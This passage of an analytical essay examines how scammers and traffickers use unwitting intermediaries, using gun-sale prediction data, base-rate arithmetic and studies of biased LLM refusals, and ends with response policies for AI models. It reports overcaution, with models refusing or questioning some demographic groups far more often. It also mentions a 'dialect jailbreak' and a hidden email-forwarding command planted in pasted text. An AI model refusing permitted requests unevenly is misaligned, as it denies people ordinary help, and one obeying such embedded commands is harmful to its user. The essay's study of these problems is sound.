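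The main objection is that adults have a right to decide what to do with their own money. About 90% of respondents to the public consultation supported the proposals, but a minority worried that the powers were intrusive. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) supported the bill but proposed letting people opt out if they applied in person, waited 30 days and attended counselling. Without such conditions, a fraudster could coach his victim through the opt-out.

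Sun replied that the law already respects autonomy because the orders are temporary and a last resort. She said that after the maximum period, the individual must be responsible for any further payments. She also pointed out that relatives, and sometimes the state, have to support people who lose their savings.

Another reply is that blocking the payments of the woman who sent S$400,000 would arguably have served what she really wanted, which was to help a fiancé, not a fraudster. This holds only if the police are right about the recipient, and the published figures do not include how many orders were mistaken or how many people appealed. He Ting Ru (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill*, asked the government to publish error rates and appeal numbers for orders under a newer anti-scam bill. The same figures would be useful here.

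The orders also block regular bill payments. Banks told the government that exempting these would require major changes to their systems, and the government has decided not to prioritise this. Joint accounts are frozen too, which affects spouses and relatives who haven't been deceived. Police can sometimes avoid an order by arranging for a trusted relative to monitor the person's transactions, if both agree.

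### Stand-ins in exams and job interviews

Coaching is also a problem in remote exams and job interviews, where someone may feed the candidate answers or take the candidate's place. Invigilators and interviewers look for a face that does not match the ID, eyes that keep leaving the screen, a second voice, headphones, and pauses before each answer.

Many of these signs also fit people who are following the rules. A blind candidate may not look at the screen, and may wear headphones to hear software read the questions aloud. A deaf candidate who uses an interpreter will have a second person on the call and will pause before answering. Someone else may need a carer in the room. Candidates can avoid some of the confusion by arranging these things in advance, but not everyone wants to disclose a disability, which this requires. Checking that the person who sits the exam is the person who enrolled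 is fairer than judging how they behave, though it won't catch someone who is getting answers through an earpiece.

North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. To appear local, they have a host in the right country receive the company's laptop at home and keep it online while they control it from abroad. Some hosts know that the identity is false, while others could plausibly think that they are providing technical support to an overseas contractor. Asking a host who believes this whether the arrangement is honest would be unproductive, because the host would sincerely say yes. An employer can learn more by looking for remote-control software or for several laptops at one address, although flatmates and legitimate support staff can produce the same pattern.

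### Which wording and timing could work in a chat?

Specific questions look more promising than general ones. Susan's cashier asked without success whether the request was genuine, while Pitts asked about the boat. ANZ advises customers that anyone telling them what to say to their bank is probably a scammer. That advice could work well for an AI assistant, because users sometimes paste in the instructions they have received. For example, the job seeker whose bank has asked about her transfers might mention that her employer told her to call them refunds. However, the evidence for specific questions comes from individual cases, and none of the trials described here compared them with general ones.

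Warnings about losing money will often be irrelevant to intermediaries. A 13-year-old who copies out a stranger's questions isn't about to lose any, and a money mule may expect to earn some. Such warnings failed against the fake tax demand, which suggests that a warning for intermediaries would have to address their reasons for helping, such as loyalty to a friend or fear of losing a job.

An assistant may be able to warn people earlier than a bank can. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* notes that a warning's effect may depend on whether it comes while someone is choosing a purchase or only when they pay. A bank usually steps in at the payment, by which time the victims Which? reported on already believed the story. People may consult an assistant days earlier, while they are still wondering about a job offer or a new friend.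 They can also read the reply in private and at their own pace, though this may help less if the coach is watching the screen or has told them to expect a warning.

The regulator also suggests that fewer, better-targeted warnings could prevent people from getting so used to them that they stop reading. An assistant that added a scam warning to every answer about money would probably have the same problem, and a user might have learned to skip the warning by the time she needed it.

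The cancel and postpone buttons are harder for an assistant to copy. A bank holds the money until the customer decides, so she can postpone the payment and still cancel it later. An assistant can suggest that she wait or call her daughter on a number she already has, but it cannot take back a script or instructions once it has supplied them. The closest it can come to a delay is to give a limited answer that helps her check the story, although she can ask for the rest in a new conversation.

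## How often do warning signs point at innocent people, and would profiling help?

If people stop reading warnings that appear too often, an assistant has to choose whom to warn or question, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. The number of mistakes depends on how well the warning signs distinguish intermediaries from everyone else and on how rare intermediaries are. Nobody has measured either for AI, but California's gun records cover enough sales to work through the problem with real numbers.

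### Ranking eight million gun sales

Laqueur, Smirniotis and McCort (2024), in *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, combined records of 7.8 million California gun transactions from 2010 to 2020 with records of guns that police recovered in crimes. They tried to predict which guns police would recover within a year of sale, the same indicator that researchers used to evaluate the stings. Police recovered 15,945 of the guns, or 0.2%, within that time.

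Their model, a random forest, consists of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of past sales. A sale's score is the share of trees that classify it as similar to sales that led to a quick recovery. The researchers gave the model 81 facts about each sale, including the buyer's age, race, arrests and earlier purchases, the type of gun, the dealer's record and the crime rate in the buyer's city. They built the model with 70% of the sales and tested it on the other 30%.

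The model's AUC ("area under the curve") was 0.85, which means it had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen sale of a crime gun higher than a randomly chosen ordinary sale. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. This is a good result, but AUC compares one crime-gun sale with one ordinary sale at a time, and in reality only about one sale in 500 leads to a quick recovery.

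Somebody also has to choose the minimum score at which a sale is flagged. The table applies the model's error rates at four possible minimums to a million sales, of which 2,000 would lead to a quick recovery.

| Minimum score | Crime guns flagged (of 2,000) | Other sales flagged (of 998,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1,480 | 199,600 | 0.7% |
| 0.50 (the default) | 1,260 | 120,800 | 1% |
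| 0.62 | 890 | 48,900 | 1.8% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 3,000 | 6% |

At the default threshold, the model finds most of the crime guns (sensitivity 0.631, false-positive rate 0.121), but about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. The strictest threshold in the table (sensitivity 0.101, false-positive rate 0.003) removes nearly all of those false alarms, but it misses 90% of the crime guns, and about 15 of every 16 flags are still wrong.

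The same calculation works for any test:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

A flag multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. At the default threshold that ratio is about 5, so odds of 1 to 499 become about 1 to 96. For half of the flagged cases to be harmful, the ratio would have to be about 499.

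The share of crime guns that a model flags is easy to confuse with the share of flagged guns that are crime guns. The riskiest 5% of sales included 45% of the quickly recovered guns, yet fewer than 2% of the sales in that group led to a quick recovery. Laqueur and colleagues seem to have confused the two shares when reporting on guns recovered from violent crimes. They write that 43% of the riskiest 5% of sales ended in such a recovery, which would be about 50,000 guns in the test data alone. The whole dataset contains only 2,132, so they presumably mean that the riskiest 5% of sales included 43% of those guns. At the default threshold, about one in 600 flags for violent crime would be correct.

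The model did much better on the sales it ranked highest. Of the 47 test sales that scored at least 0.98, police recovered 35 of the guns within a year, a precision of 74%. But the test data contained about 4,800 quickly recovered guns, so these 35 were fewer than 1% of them. OCBC's mule detector also benefits from a high cut-off. Zhang and colleagues measured a precision of 91% at their chosen score in a test on past cases. A short list of extreme cases can therefore be fairly reliable, but it shouldn't be expected to catch the rest.

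### What a recovered gun proves

Some quickly recovered guns did not come from straw purchases. Owners had reported 6.9% of those in California lost or stolen. Koper (2007), in *Crime Gun Risk Factors*, matched 235,011 Maryland handgun sales from the 1990s with police recoveries across the country. Where the records identified the person who had the gun, that person was the last registered buyer 19% to 28% of the time. The precision for straw purchases is therefore probably lower than the table's figures.

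There is also an error in the other direction. Police never find many of the guns that criminals use, so some of the "false alarms" must be undiscovered straw purchases. Suppose there were four undiscovered straw purchases for every quickly recovered gun, and the model flagged both at the same rate. Precision at the default threshold would rise to about 5%, which would still mean 19 innocent customers flagged for every straw buyer.

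These predictions may also be harder to make in California because the state limits most buyers to one gun a month, which removes bulk buying, one of the more useful signs elsewhere. On the other hand, few American dealers could consult a database of their customers' arrests and past purchases.

Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Laqueur and colleagues suggest sending high-risk buyers a letter about the law during California's ten-day waiting period. Honest buyers would lose little by reading it, but refusing 120,800 of them in every million buyers would be hard to defend. In an earlier randomised trial they describe, people sent such a letter were just as likely to collect their guns but later reported more of them stolen. Some buyers may have become more honest about losing guns, or may have wanted to protect themselves after passing one on.

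### The same detector among fewer mules

Ahmad and Deodhar's detector for Indian bank accounts separates the two groups far better than the gun model does, with a sensitivity about 180 times its false-positive rate. But its 83% precision depends on mules making up 2.6% of the accounts in the test. Ahmad and Deodhar mention a similar study at a Norwegian bank where the harmful share was well under 1%.

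The table keeps the detector's error rates and changes only the share of mules.

| Mules as a share of accounts | Mules flagged per million accounts | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 23,500 | 4,820 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 4,950 | 2% |

A bank with fewer mules would have about the same number of false alarms but would catch far fewer mules. It could raise the threshold for flagging accounts to improve precision, but it would then miss more of them. The error rates might also differ at another bank, since its customers would behave differently.

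Nobody knows what share of requests to an AI assistant come from intermediaries. If it is one in 10,000, a detector as good as the Indian one would be wrong about 98% of the people it flagged. An assistant judging a single message has much less information than a bank with an account's history, so it would probably do worse. This is a strong reason not to treat a suspicious-looking request as proof of anything.

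### What age, race and sex add

More information can improve a weak detector, and traits such as age and race help predict which guns end up in crimes. The buyer's age influenced the Californian model's scores more than any other factor. Race came fourth, after the calibre and type of gun. Buyers of quickly recovered guns were 34 on average, compared with 44 for other buyers. Black buyers accounted for 19% of the quickly recovered guns but less than 4% of the rest. Women accounted for 16% of the quickly recovered guns and 9% of the rest.

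Yet when Laqueur and colleagues rebuilt the model without race, its accuracy barely fell, with AUC going from 0.85 to 0.84. They think this is because many of the predictors overlap. But the model could still treat Black and white buyers differently. The researchers seem to have kept a measure of how many people from racial and ethnic minorities live in the buyer's neighbourhood, which the model can use to partly infer the buyer's race. To check, they would need to compare false-positive rates for honest buyers of different races.

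The evidence on women who buy guns shows how a real difference between groups can be nearly useless for judging individuals. Vital City's article on women and straw purchasing says that handguns bought by women in Maryland were 57% more likely to turn up in crimes than those bought by men. Koper's study, the source of this figure, gives it as "up to 57%", the highest of several estimates. After adjustment for the type of gun, the dealer and the buyer's age, race and county, the statewide estimate was about 22%. It was about 51% for guns that police found with somebody other than the buyer, which are more likely to be straw purchases.

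Koper's raw counts make it possible to work out what would happen if dealers acted on this difference.

| Buyer | Handguns sold | Later recovered by police | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,874 | 1,123 | 4.9% |
| Men | 212,137 | 6,452 | 3.0% |
| Anyone who had earlier bought a crime gun | 2,423 | 212 | 8.8% |

Police recovered about 5% of the women's handguns during the study, compared with about 3% of handguns overall, which is the rate dealers would have achieved by questioning customers at random. If dealers had questioned every woman, they would have questioned the buyers of 21,751 guns that police did not recover, and would have missed the 85% of crime guns that men bought.

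Having bought a crime gun before is a better warning sign than being a woman, and it is based on something the buyer did. But it is far from proof, because police never recovered 91% of these buyers' later guns. It also applies to only about 1% of sales, so a dealer who relied on it would miss nearly all crime guns.

The racial difference in Maryland was much larger. Police recovered 11.8% of Black buyers' handguns and 1.4% of white buyers' handguns. But they never recovered 88% of the Black buyers' guns, so a dealer who suspected every Black customer would usually be wrong.

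These figures also reflect whom police search. Two-thirds of the recovered Maryland guns came from weapons offences, such as carrying a gun illegally, while about 16% came from investigations of violent crime. Police discover illegal carrying mainly by stopping and searching people, so a group they search more often will appear to supply more crime guns. Laqueur and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the racial difference comes from policing, crime or other factors related to race.

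Robinson, McCort and colleagues (2024), in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, found some evidence that policing affects which guns are recovered. They followed 4.3 million Californian handguns and again found that a gun was more likely to be recovered if its buyer was young, female, Black or Hispanic. But the association with race varied according to whether the buyer had previously been arrested only for a minor infraction, which they used as a rough indicator of over-policing. If policing explains part of the pattern, a model trained on these records would be more likely to flag the people whom police already search most.

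### Should a safeguard use traits anyway?

The main argument for using traits is that they contain some information, and ignoring it means either missing more crime guns or bothering more innocent customers. According to Vital City, ATF investigators consider it a very strong sign of trafficking when police find a recently sold gun on a man and a woman bought it. Women bought nearly 20% of the crime guns that ATF traced between 2017 and 2023, but possessed only 8% of those police recovered. Half of the crime guns women bought were recovered within 620 days of sale, compared with 1,137 days for those men bought.

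However, an investigator starts with a gun that has already turned up in a crime and knows that its buyer and its possessor are different people. Straw purchases are common among such guns, so even a modest clue can be decisive. A dealer starts with an ordinary customer, who is very unlikely to be a straw buyer. The dealer can conclude much less from the same clue, and an AI assistant is in the dealer's position.

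Another argument is that some traits indicate a need for protection. A 13-year-old is easier to manipulate than a 40-year-old, which is one reason for AI companies to predict users' ages. This is a good reason for an assistant to be more careful about what it tells any child about weapons. The assistant can do that without suspecting a particular child of working for somebody, and it would be a mistake to treat the child's age as evidence of that.

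Profiling by traits also makes the same innocent people suffer its mistakes repeatedly. An honest customer who seems nervous on one visit may be relaxed on the next, but a young Black woman who arouses suspicion because of who she is can do nothing to avoid it. Beneficiaries can adapt to profiling. A trafficker who learns that dealers question young women can send an older man instead, but will find it harder to avoid telling the buyer which gun to get.

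Traits are even less reliable in a chat, since the assistant usually knows only what users write. A coach can tell a child to claim to be a 45-year-old chemistry teacher. If the assistant profiled users, honest people who mentioned their age or background would face extra questions, while the coached child would avoid such questions.

### Looking at dealers instead of customers

Researchers can also use sales records to find risky shops. *Identifying high-risk firearms dealers* used machine learning on Californian records from 2010 to 2021 to predict which dealers would be in the top 5% in a given year for selling guns that turned up in crimes within a year. One model ranked dealers by the number of these guns they sold and had an AUC of 0.95. Another ranked them by the share of their sales these guns made up and had an AUC of 0.86.

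The study also reports a measure that, unlike AUC, reflects the base rate. It averages precision over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score 0.05, and the two models scored 0.72 and 0.43. Dealers with predictions above 0.90 in the first model sold an average of 33 quickly recovered guns a year and were consistently in the top 5%.

The main advantage of this approach is its higher base rate, which is 5% by definition rather than 0.2%. At that base rate, even a test with the same error rates as the default sale-level model would have a precision of about 22%. Dealers also leave more evidence than a single buyer, and the previous year's crime guns were among the best predictors. Koper found that 31 Maryland dealers, 5% of the state's total, had sold about three-quarters of the crime guns. An inspector could visit all 31, whereas nobody could investigate every customer.

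The AUC of 0.95 partly reflects dealer size, since a shop that sells many guns will tend to sell many crime guns even if its staff are careful. The model based on shares avoids this problem but is less accurate. Profiling can also happen indirectly, because the key predictors include the average age of a dealer's customers and the local rate of gun robberies and assaults. A careful dealer in a poor neighbourhood might get more inspections than a careless one in a rich suburb. Still, an unnecessary inspection burdens a licensed business that has agreed to be inspected, and it doesn't make any customer a suspect.

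### Do language models already treat users differently?

An assistant may guess details such as a user's sex and age from what they write and how they write it, even though it has no form listing them. Researchers have tested whether this affects refusals by giving models the same request with different introductions.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, ran an early test of whether GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, refused some users more than others. They sent it more than 225,000 requests, most of them preceded by a short ChatGPT-written biography of an imaginary user. They kept only borderline requests, which the model refused for some users and answered for others. The model refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often when they asked for censored or illegal information.

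It also tended to refuse requests for political arguments that the user would probably dislike. It refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% for liberals. It refused left-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals.

The political differences are more convincing than the differences by sex, age and ethnicity. When Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for censored information differed significantly between the sets. Each set had only five biographies, so some of the differences between groups may come from details ChatGPT happened to invent.

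Less educated users and non-native English speakers may also get worse answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues added user biographies to factual multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. All three models were less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or a foreign background. They were also more likely to withhold information from these users and to sound condescending. The questions covered science and common misconceptions, so there was no obvious safety reason to withhold the answers.

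Newer models show a more mixed pattern. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models one of 2,700 user profiles, then asked them questions from national election surveys. The profiles varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Largest difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Race: Indigenous 43%, mixed race 25% |
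| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Ideology: conservative 26%, neutral 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Ideology: conservative 13%, liberal 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | None above 5 percentage points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | None above 5 percentage points |

For the two Llama models, refusal rates differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points across education levels, and by similar amounts across ages and genders. The racial differences varied by model. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most often, while Llama 3.1 refused them less often than most other groups. A developer therefore cannot assume that its model has the same bias as another developer's.

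These were opinion questions on subjects such as abortion, where a model may have good reason not to take sides, so the results may not apply to requests about weapons or fraud. The five-percentage-point threshold could also miss large relative differences. GPT-6 Luna refused so rarely that it could refuse one group three times as often as another and the gap would still be below the threshold.

Language seems to affect refusals less than it did, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. These figures include only explicit refusals that gave no useful information, so they exclude vague or evasive answers.

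### Clarifying questions can be unequal too

Haq and Saldías tested whether a model responds to a user's stated identity or to their dialect. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, and asked the models to complete each in one sentence. Some prompts began with an introduction such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no introduction but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the English dialect of Singapore.

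Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were white. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were "soft refusals", such as asking the user for the full prompt.

| Apparent user | Soft refusals by Gemma, out of about 2,200 prompts |
|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 630 |
| Says he is white or Singaporean | About 424 each, on average |
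| Writes in African American Vernacular English | 116 |
| Writes in standard English, no introduction | 95 |
| Writes in Singlish | 16 |

Given half a sentence as a prompt, Gemma asked for the rest more than six times as often when the user said he was Black as when the user said nothing about himself. Asking is reasonable, but the difference in rates is a problem. Much of the gap comes from users introducing themselves at all, since white and Singaporean users who did so also got many more of these replies. The rest appears to depend on the race they stated.

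Haq and Saldías describe the low refusal rates for dialect as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safeguards. That overstates the result, because completing a Wikipedia sentence is harmless, and African American Vernacular English drew soft refusals slightly more often than standard English when there was no introduction. The researchers also wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results. The refusal findings come from one fairly small model.

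The result still matters for intermediaries, because a clarifying question seems like a gentle alternative to refusal. One question does little harm, but if an assistant asks some groups to explain themselves six times as often as others, those users will spend more time getting ordinary help, and some will give up.

Standard tests for bias may not detect this. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, point out that bias audits often throw away refusals before scoring a model's answers. They asked three small models about people with various mental health conditions, describing each person, not the user, as either American or North Korean. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, similarly found that refusals of hateful requests depend on which group the request targets.

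Two of the models in Kashif and colleagues' test never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 questions about how it would feel about a North Korean in everyday situations, such as renting a room to one, but 20 of 60 about an American. On questions about what somebody should do, for example about a request for housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans.

The researchers then put the refusals back and ran seven common tools for measuring bias, including word lists and language models acting as judges. None of the tools identified the unequal refusals. Most of those that could distinguish between answers scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the model look fairer to North Koreans. One word list reported a larger gap, but only because it contains "can" and the tool split "can't" in two.

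A small technical detail also had a large effect on the results. Llama sometimes wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the original search for refusals did not recognise. Correcting this raised the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals in the second set of questions from 1.15 to 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group and counting answers that begin with a disclaimer as a separate category. An audit covering intermediaries would also need to count clarifying questions and limited answers. Otherwise, a developer could replace refusals with questions and report equally low refusal rates for every group, even if nearly all the questions went to one group.

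## How should a model answer when it cannot tell who will benefit?

A developer can make its model ask every group the same questions, but it must still decide what the model should tell people it knows almost nothing about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent, or what will happen to the answer afterwards. The problem is worse when the beneficiary is hidden, because an unwitting user doesn't know what will happen to the answer either.

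### What the companies tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to assume that users mean well when a request is ambiguous (OpenAI, 2025). A shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods should get a list of them, without detailed instructions, although a thief could send the same message. OpenAI treats the thief's case as human misuse and may act against his account.

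If an answer is dangerous enough, good intentions don't justify giving it. Models must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, though they can describe the drug and its dangers in general terms. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models relies mainly on principles but includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Fixed limits suit intermediaries well because they apply equally whether the sender is lying, sincere or frightened.

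One example in the Spec resembles the problem of hidden beneficiaries. A 41-year-old father who is considering voting for a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, OpenAI explains, anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The model therefore needs a reply that is acceptable for everyone who might send that message, including impostors.

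Some of the other rules fit intermediaries less well. For example, OpenAI says a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but refuse someone who says he wants to build it. A coached intermediary won't mention a plan to build it, and an unwitting one has no such plan. The rule could even penalise honesty, because a child who repeats what his online contact is planning would be refused a number he could have got by leaving that out. However, anyone can work out the volume of a sphere, and OpenAI says the model should refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the plan, not because refusing would stop it.

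OpenAI also allows models to translate or correct restricted material that the user provides, as long as they add nothing dangerous, reasoning that the user already has the material and could use other tools. This makes sense for a document about drugs, but a scam message does no damage until the victim can read it, so the translation may be what the scammer needs most. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to prevent scams through the model's behaviour, because the harm depends on what people do with the text, and says it addresses them mainly at the system level.

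Under the Spec, if a user pastes in an article that contains a hidden command to forward her emails, the model should also treat that command as information and not obey it. This protects her from whoever wrote the article, but it doesn't help much when a child pastes in a stranger's questions and wants them answered, because he is making the request himself. Still, a model that keeps track of which words are the user's own can notice a behavioural signal that it would otherwise miss.

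OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles covering users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or efforts to conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, they should intervene early and encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI updated the Spec again in August 2026, but the notes list no change to the rules described above.

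OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests the company now uses to measure how well they follow it. The tests are designed to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. Even a perfect score would show only that a model follows the rules, not whether they suit a user who is sincere but deceived.

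### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was safe, and then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much this decision could depend on wording. o3, an older OpenAI model, gave technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details. Someone coaching an innocent intermediary would only need to find a wording that works.

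*Safe-completion* training teaches a model to give the most helpful answer it safely can. The model answers harmless requests in full. If some details would be dangerous, it answers in general terms, and if even that would be unsafe, it declines and suggests alternatives.

During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.45. A more general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a higher reward, 0.6. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. A flat refusal also gets a low reward, because it neither explains itself nor suggests a safer way to reach the user's goal, both of which count as helpful.

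OpenAI now judges the safety of answers to crime-related requests by whether they would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting is not. Models still refuse users who clearly say they intend harm.

The researchers compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training: one used refusal training and the other used safe-completion training. Reviewers looked at answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's mistakes also tended to be less serious, but it did slightly worse in automated grading on openly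 malicious requests for help with crime.

OpenAI was testing its own method, and the graders judged each prompt without knowing who had sent it or how the answer was used. Still, the method suits cases involving innocent intermediaries better than judging intent does. Its weakness is that it can miss the misuse of text that is harmless in itself. For example, a friendly message to a lonely widower could get full marks for safety even if a scam compound had ordered it.

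*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider research trend away from bare refusals and towards explanations and safer alternatives. This trend matters particularly for unwitting intermediaries, because an explanation might change the mind of someone who thinks she is doing a favour, while a determined criminal would learn nothing new from it.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Safe-completion training scores each answer without asking how many of the people who send a message have a harmful beneficiary behind them. A simple calculation can take this into account. Suppose a developer wants one policy for everyone who sends a particular message, and let

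- *p* be the share of senders with a harmful beneficiary
- *b* be the benefit of a full answer to each of the other senders
- *H* be the expected harm that a full answer adds in a harmful case
- *c* be what ordinary senders lose if they get a limited answer with a warning instead
- *w* be the value of that warning to an intermediary
- *h* be the harm that the limited answer still adds in a harmful case.

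If a refusal counts as 0, the average value of the other two responses is

full help = (1 − p)b − pH

limited answer = (1 − p)(b − c) + p(w − h)

*H* counts only the harm that the answer adds, so it is small for information that the beneficiary could easily find elsewhere.

Suppose 2% of senders have a harmful beneficiary, and b = 1, H = 100, c = 0.2, w = 10 and h = 10. Full help is then worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and a limited answer is worth 0.78. These figures are invented to illustrate the method, so it is more useful to see how the result changes as they vary.

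| Change to the example | Full help | Limited answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.02 | 0.78 | Limited answer |
| Only one sender in 1,000 has a harmful beneficiary | 0.90 | 0.80 | Full help |
| Intermediaries ignore the warning (w = 0) | −1.02 | 0.58 | Limited answer |
| They ignore it, and the limited answer leaves half the harm (w = 0, h = 50) | −1.02 | −0.22 | Refusal |
| One sender in a million has a harmful beneficiary, but H is 10 million | −9.00 | 0.80 | Limited answer |

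If only *p* changes from the original figures, full help is better than a limited answer only when fewer than about one sender in 500 has a harmful beneficiary. (In general, the odds must be below c ÷ (H + w − h).) When *H* is 10 million, full help is worse than refusing unless the share is below one in ten million, and no developer could be confident of that. When *H* is very small, a warning mainly bothers ordinary users.

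The method has two problems. Nobody knows *p*, and *p* can change in response to the policy. If coaches learn that a model always helps people who mention a school project, more of the people who mention one will be intermediaries.

The calculation also adds up benefits and harms to different people. In the table's second row, small conveniences for 999 people outweigh serious expected harm to a stranger who never agreed to the trade. Some people would reject that trade whatever the numbers, and the choice of units hides this disagreement.

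Averages also hide differences between intermediaries. Suppose half of them are coerced, and a warning is worth −20 to each of these people because the coercer reads it and punishes them. The average value of the warning falls from 10 to −5, but the limited answer is still worth 0.48, so the policy looks fine even though it makes the most vulnerable people worse off. A refusal may also get them punished, so valuing it at 0 is wrong for them.

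Finally, the formula doesn't rule out profiling. If young women were more likely to be straw buyers, it would give them a higher *p*. A developer has to decide separately to use one *p* for everyone who sends the message, whatever their traits. Judging by the gun data, this loses little accuracy.

Despite these problems, the calculation supports three rules that don't require a precise value for *p*.

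### Withhold the most dangerous details from everyone

A model should withhold the details that make explosives or mass-casualty weapons work, no matter who asks or why.

This makes it harder for people with legitimate needs to get help. In Yuan and colleagues' example, GPT-5 declined to give the firing details but told anyone working on a professional display to use the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed pyrotechnician. A real professional loses some time but can still do the job. For researchers with no such alternative, a developer could check credentials outside the conversation, where a coached story is less useful.

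Another objection is that much of this information is available elsewhere. If it is easy to find, withholding it achieves little and the rule shouldn't cover it. But a model can put scattered facts together and explain why an attempt failed, which a search engine does less well. The list of forbidden topics should still be short, or the rule will block harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

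The rule does not stop someone from splitting a project into innocent-looking questions and having several children ask them, and no policy on individual answers can do much about that.

Assuming that the device the 13-year-old asks about could kill someone, a suitable reply might be:

> I can't tell anyone how to build this or what goes into it. It could kill the person making it. If someone you met online wants to know, you don't have to find out for him. People sometimes get others to ask so they don't get caught themselves. I hope you'll show the messages to a parent, a teacher or another adult you trust, and keep them even if he tells you to delete them. If you want to make a video yourself, I can help you plan one that doesn't need anything dangerous.

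The model would refuse whatever his age and whether or not it believed him. His age affects only the advice to talk to a parent or teacher. The second half of the reply is useful only if its "if" clause is true of him. The model could also give the sentence about people who get others to ask to an adult who sent the same questions, since an adult might become involved in the same way.

A model should be careful about the alternatives it offers when it refuses. In one of the Spec's examples, the model refuses to explain how to build a remotely detonated bomb, then offers to describe how people approach remote activation in fields such as robotics. That offer might satisfy a curious engineer, but it would give a child running errands for a stranger something to take back to the stranger and a reason to continue.

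### Explain the scheme in the middle range

Many requests are usually innocent but can also be a step in a known scheme. Examples include requests for help with explaining transfers to a bank, buying a gun, or keeping a company laptop at home for someone else. A model should help with the legitimate need, explain how the scheme works and what legal risk the requester would face, and ask everyone who makes that kind of request the same question.

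OpenAI's Model Spec tells models that, unless another rule forbids the answer, they should assume the best when a user's intent is unclear and never ask about it in order to decide whether to refuse. One of its examples of bad behaviour is a model asking whether the user plans to build a bomb. The rule against asking is sensible, because liars and unwitting intermediaries would both say no.

A question can also help a user notice something odd about her situation, as Pitts's questions did for the woman buying a boat. The model should give the limited answer straight away instead of waiting for her response, so that the question doesn't become a test. It should also prefer questions that she will have to answer anyway. A bank will want to know whose money it is, and she will have to state on a gun dealer's form who the actual buyer is, so the model can present such questions as preparation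 for those steps.

The question is still partly a test, because a bad answer can make the model less willing to help. If the job seeker replies that her boss wants her to lie, the model shouldn't write the lie. But it shouldn't write a lie for anyone, so she loses no help she was entitled to by answering honestly.

Asking every user for clarification is important because a coached user will leave out the revealing detail, such as a boyfriend who chose the gun. It also fits OpenAI's aim for models to apply the same standards across similar situations, and OpenAI says that written guidance helps reduce variation across similar prompts. A developer should still check who gets the questions in practice, because Gemma asked for clarification unevenly.

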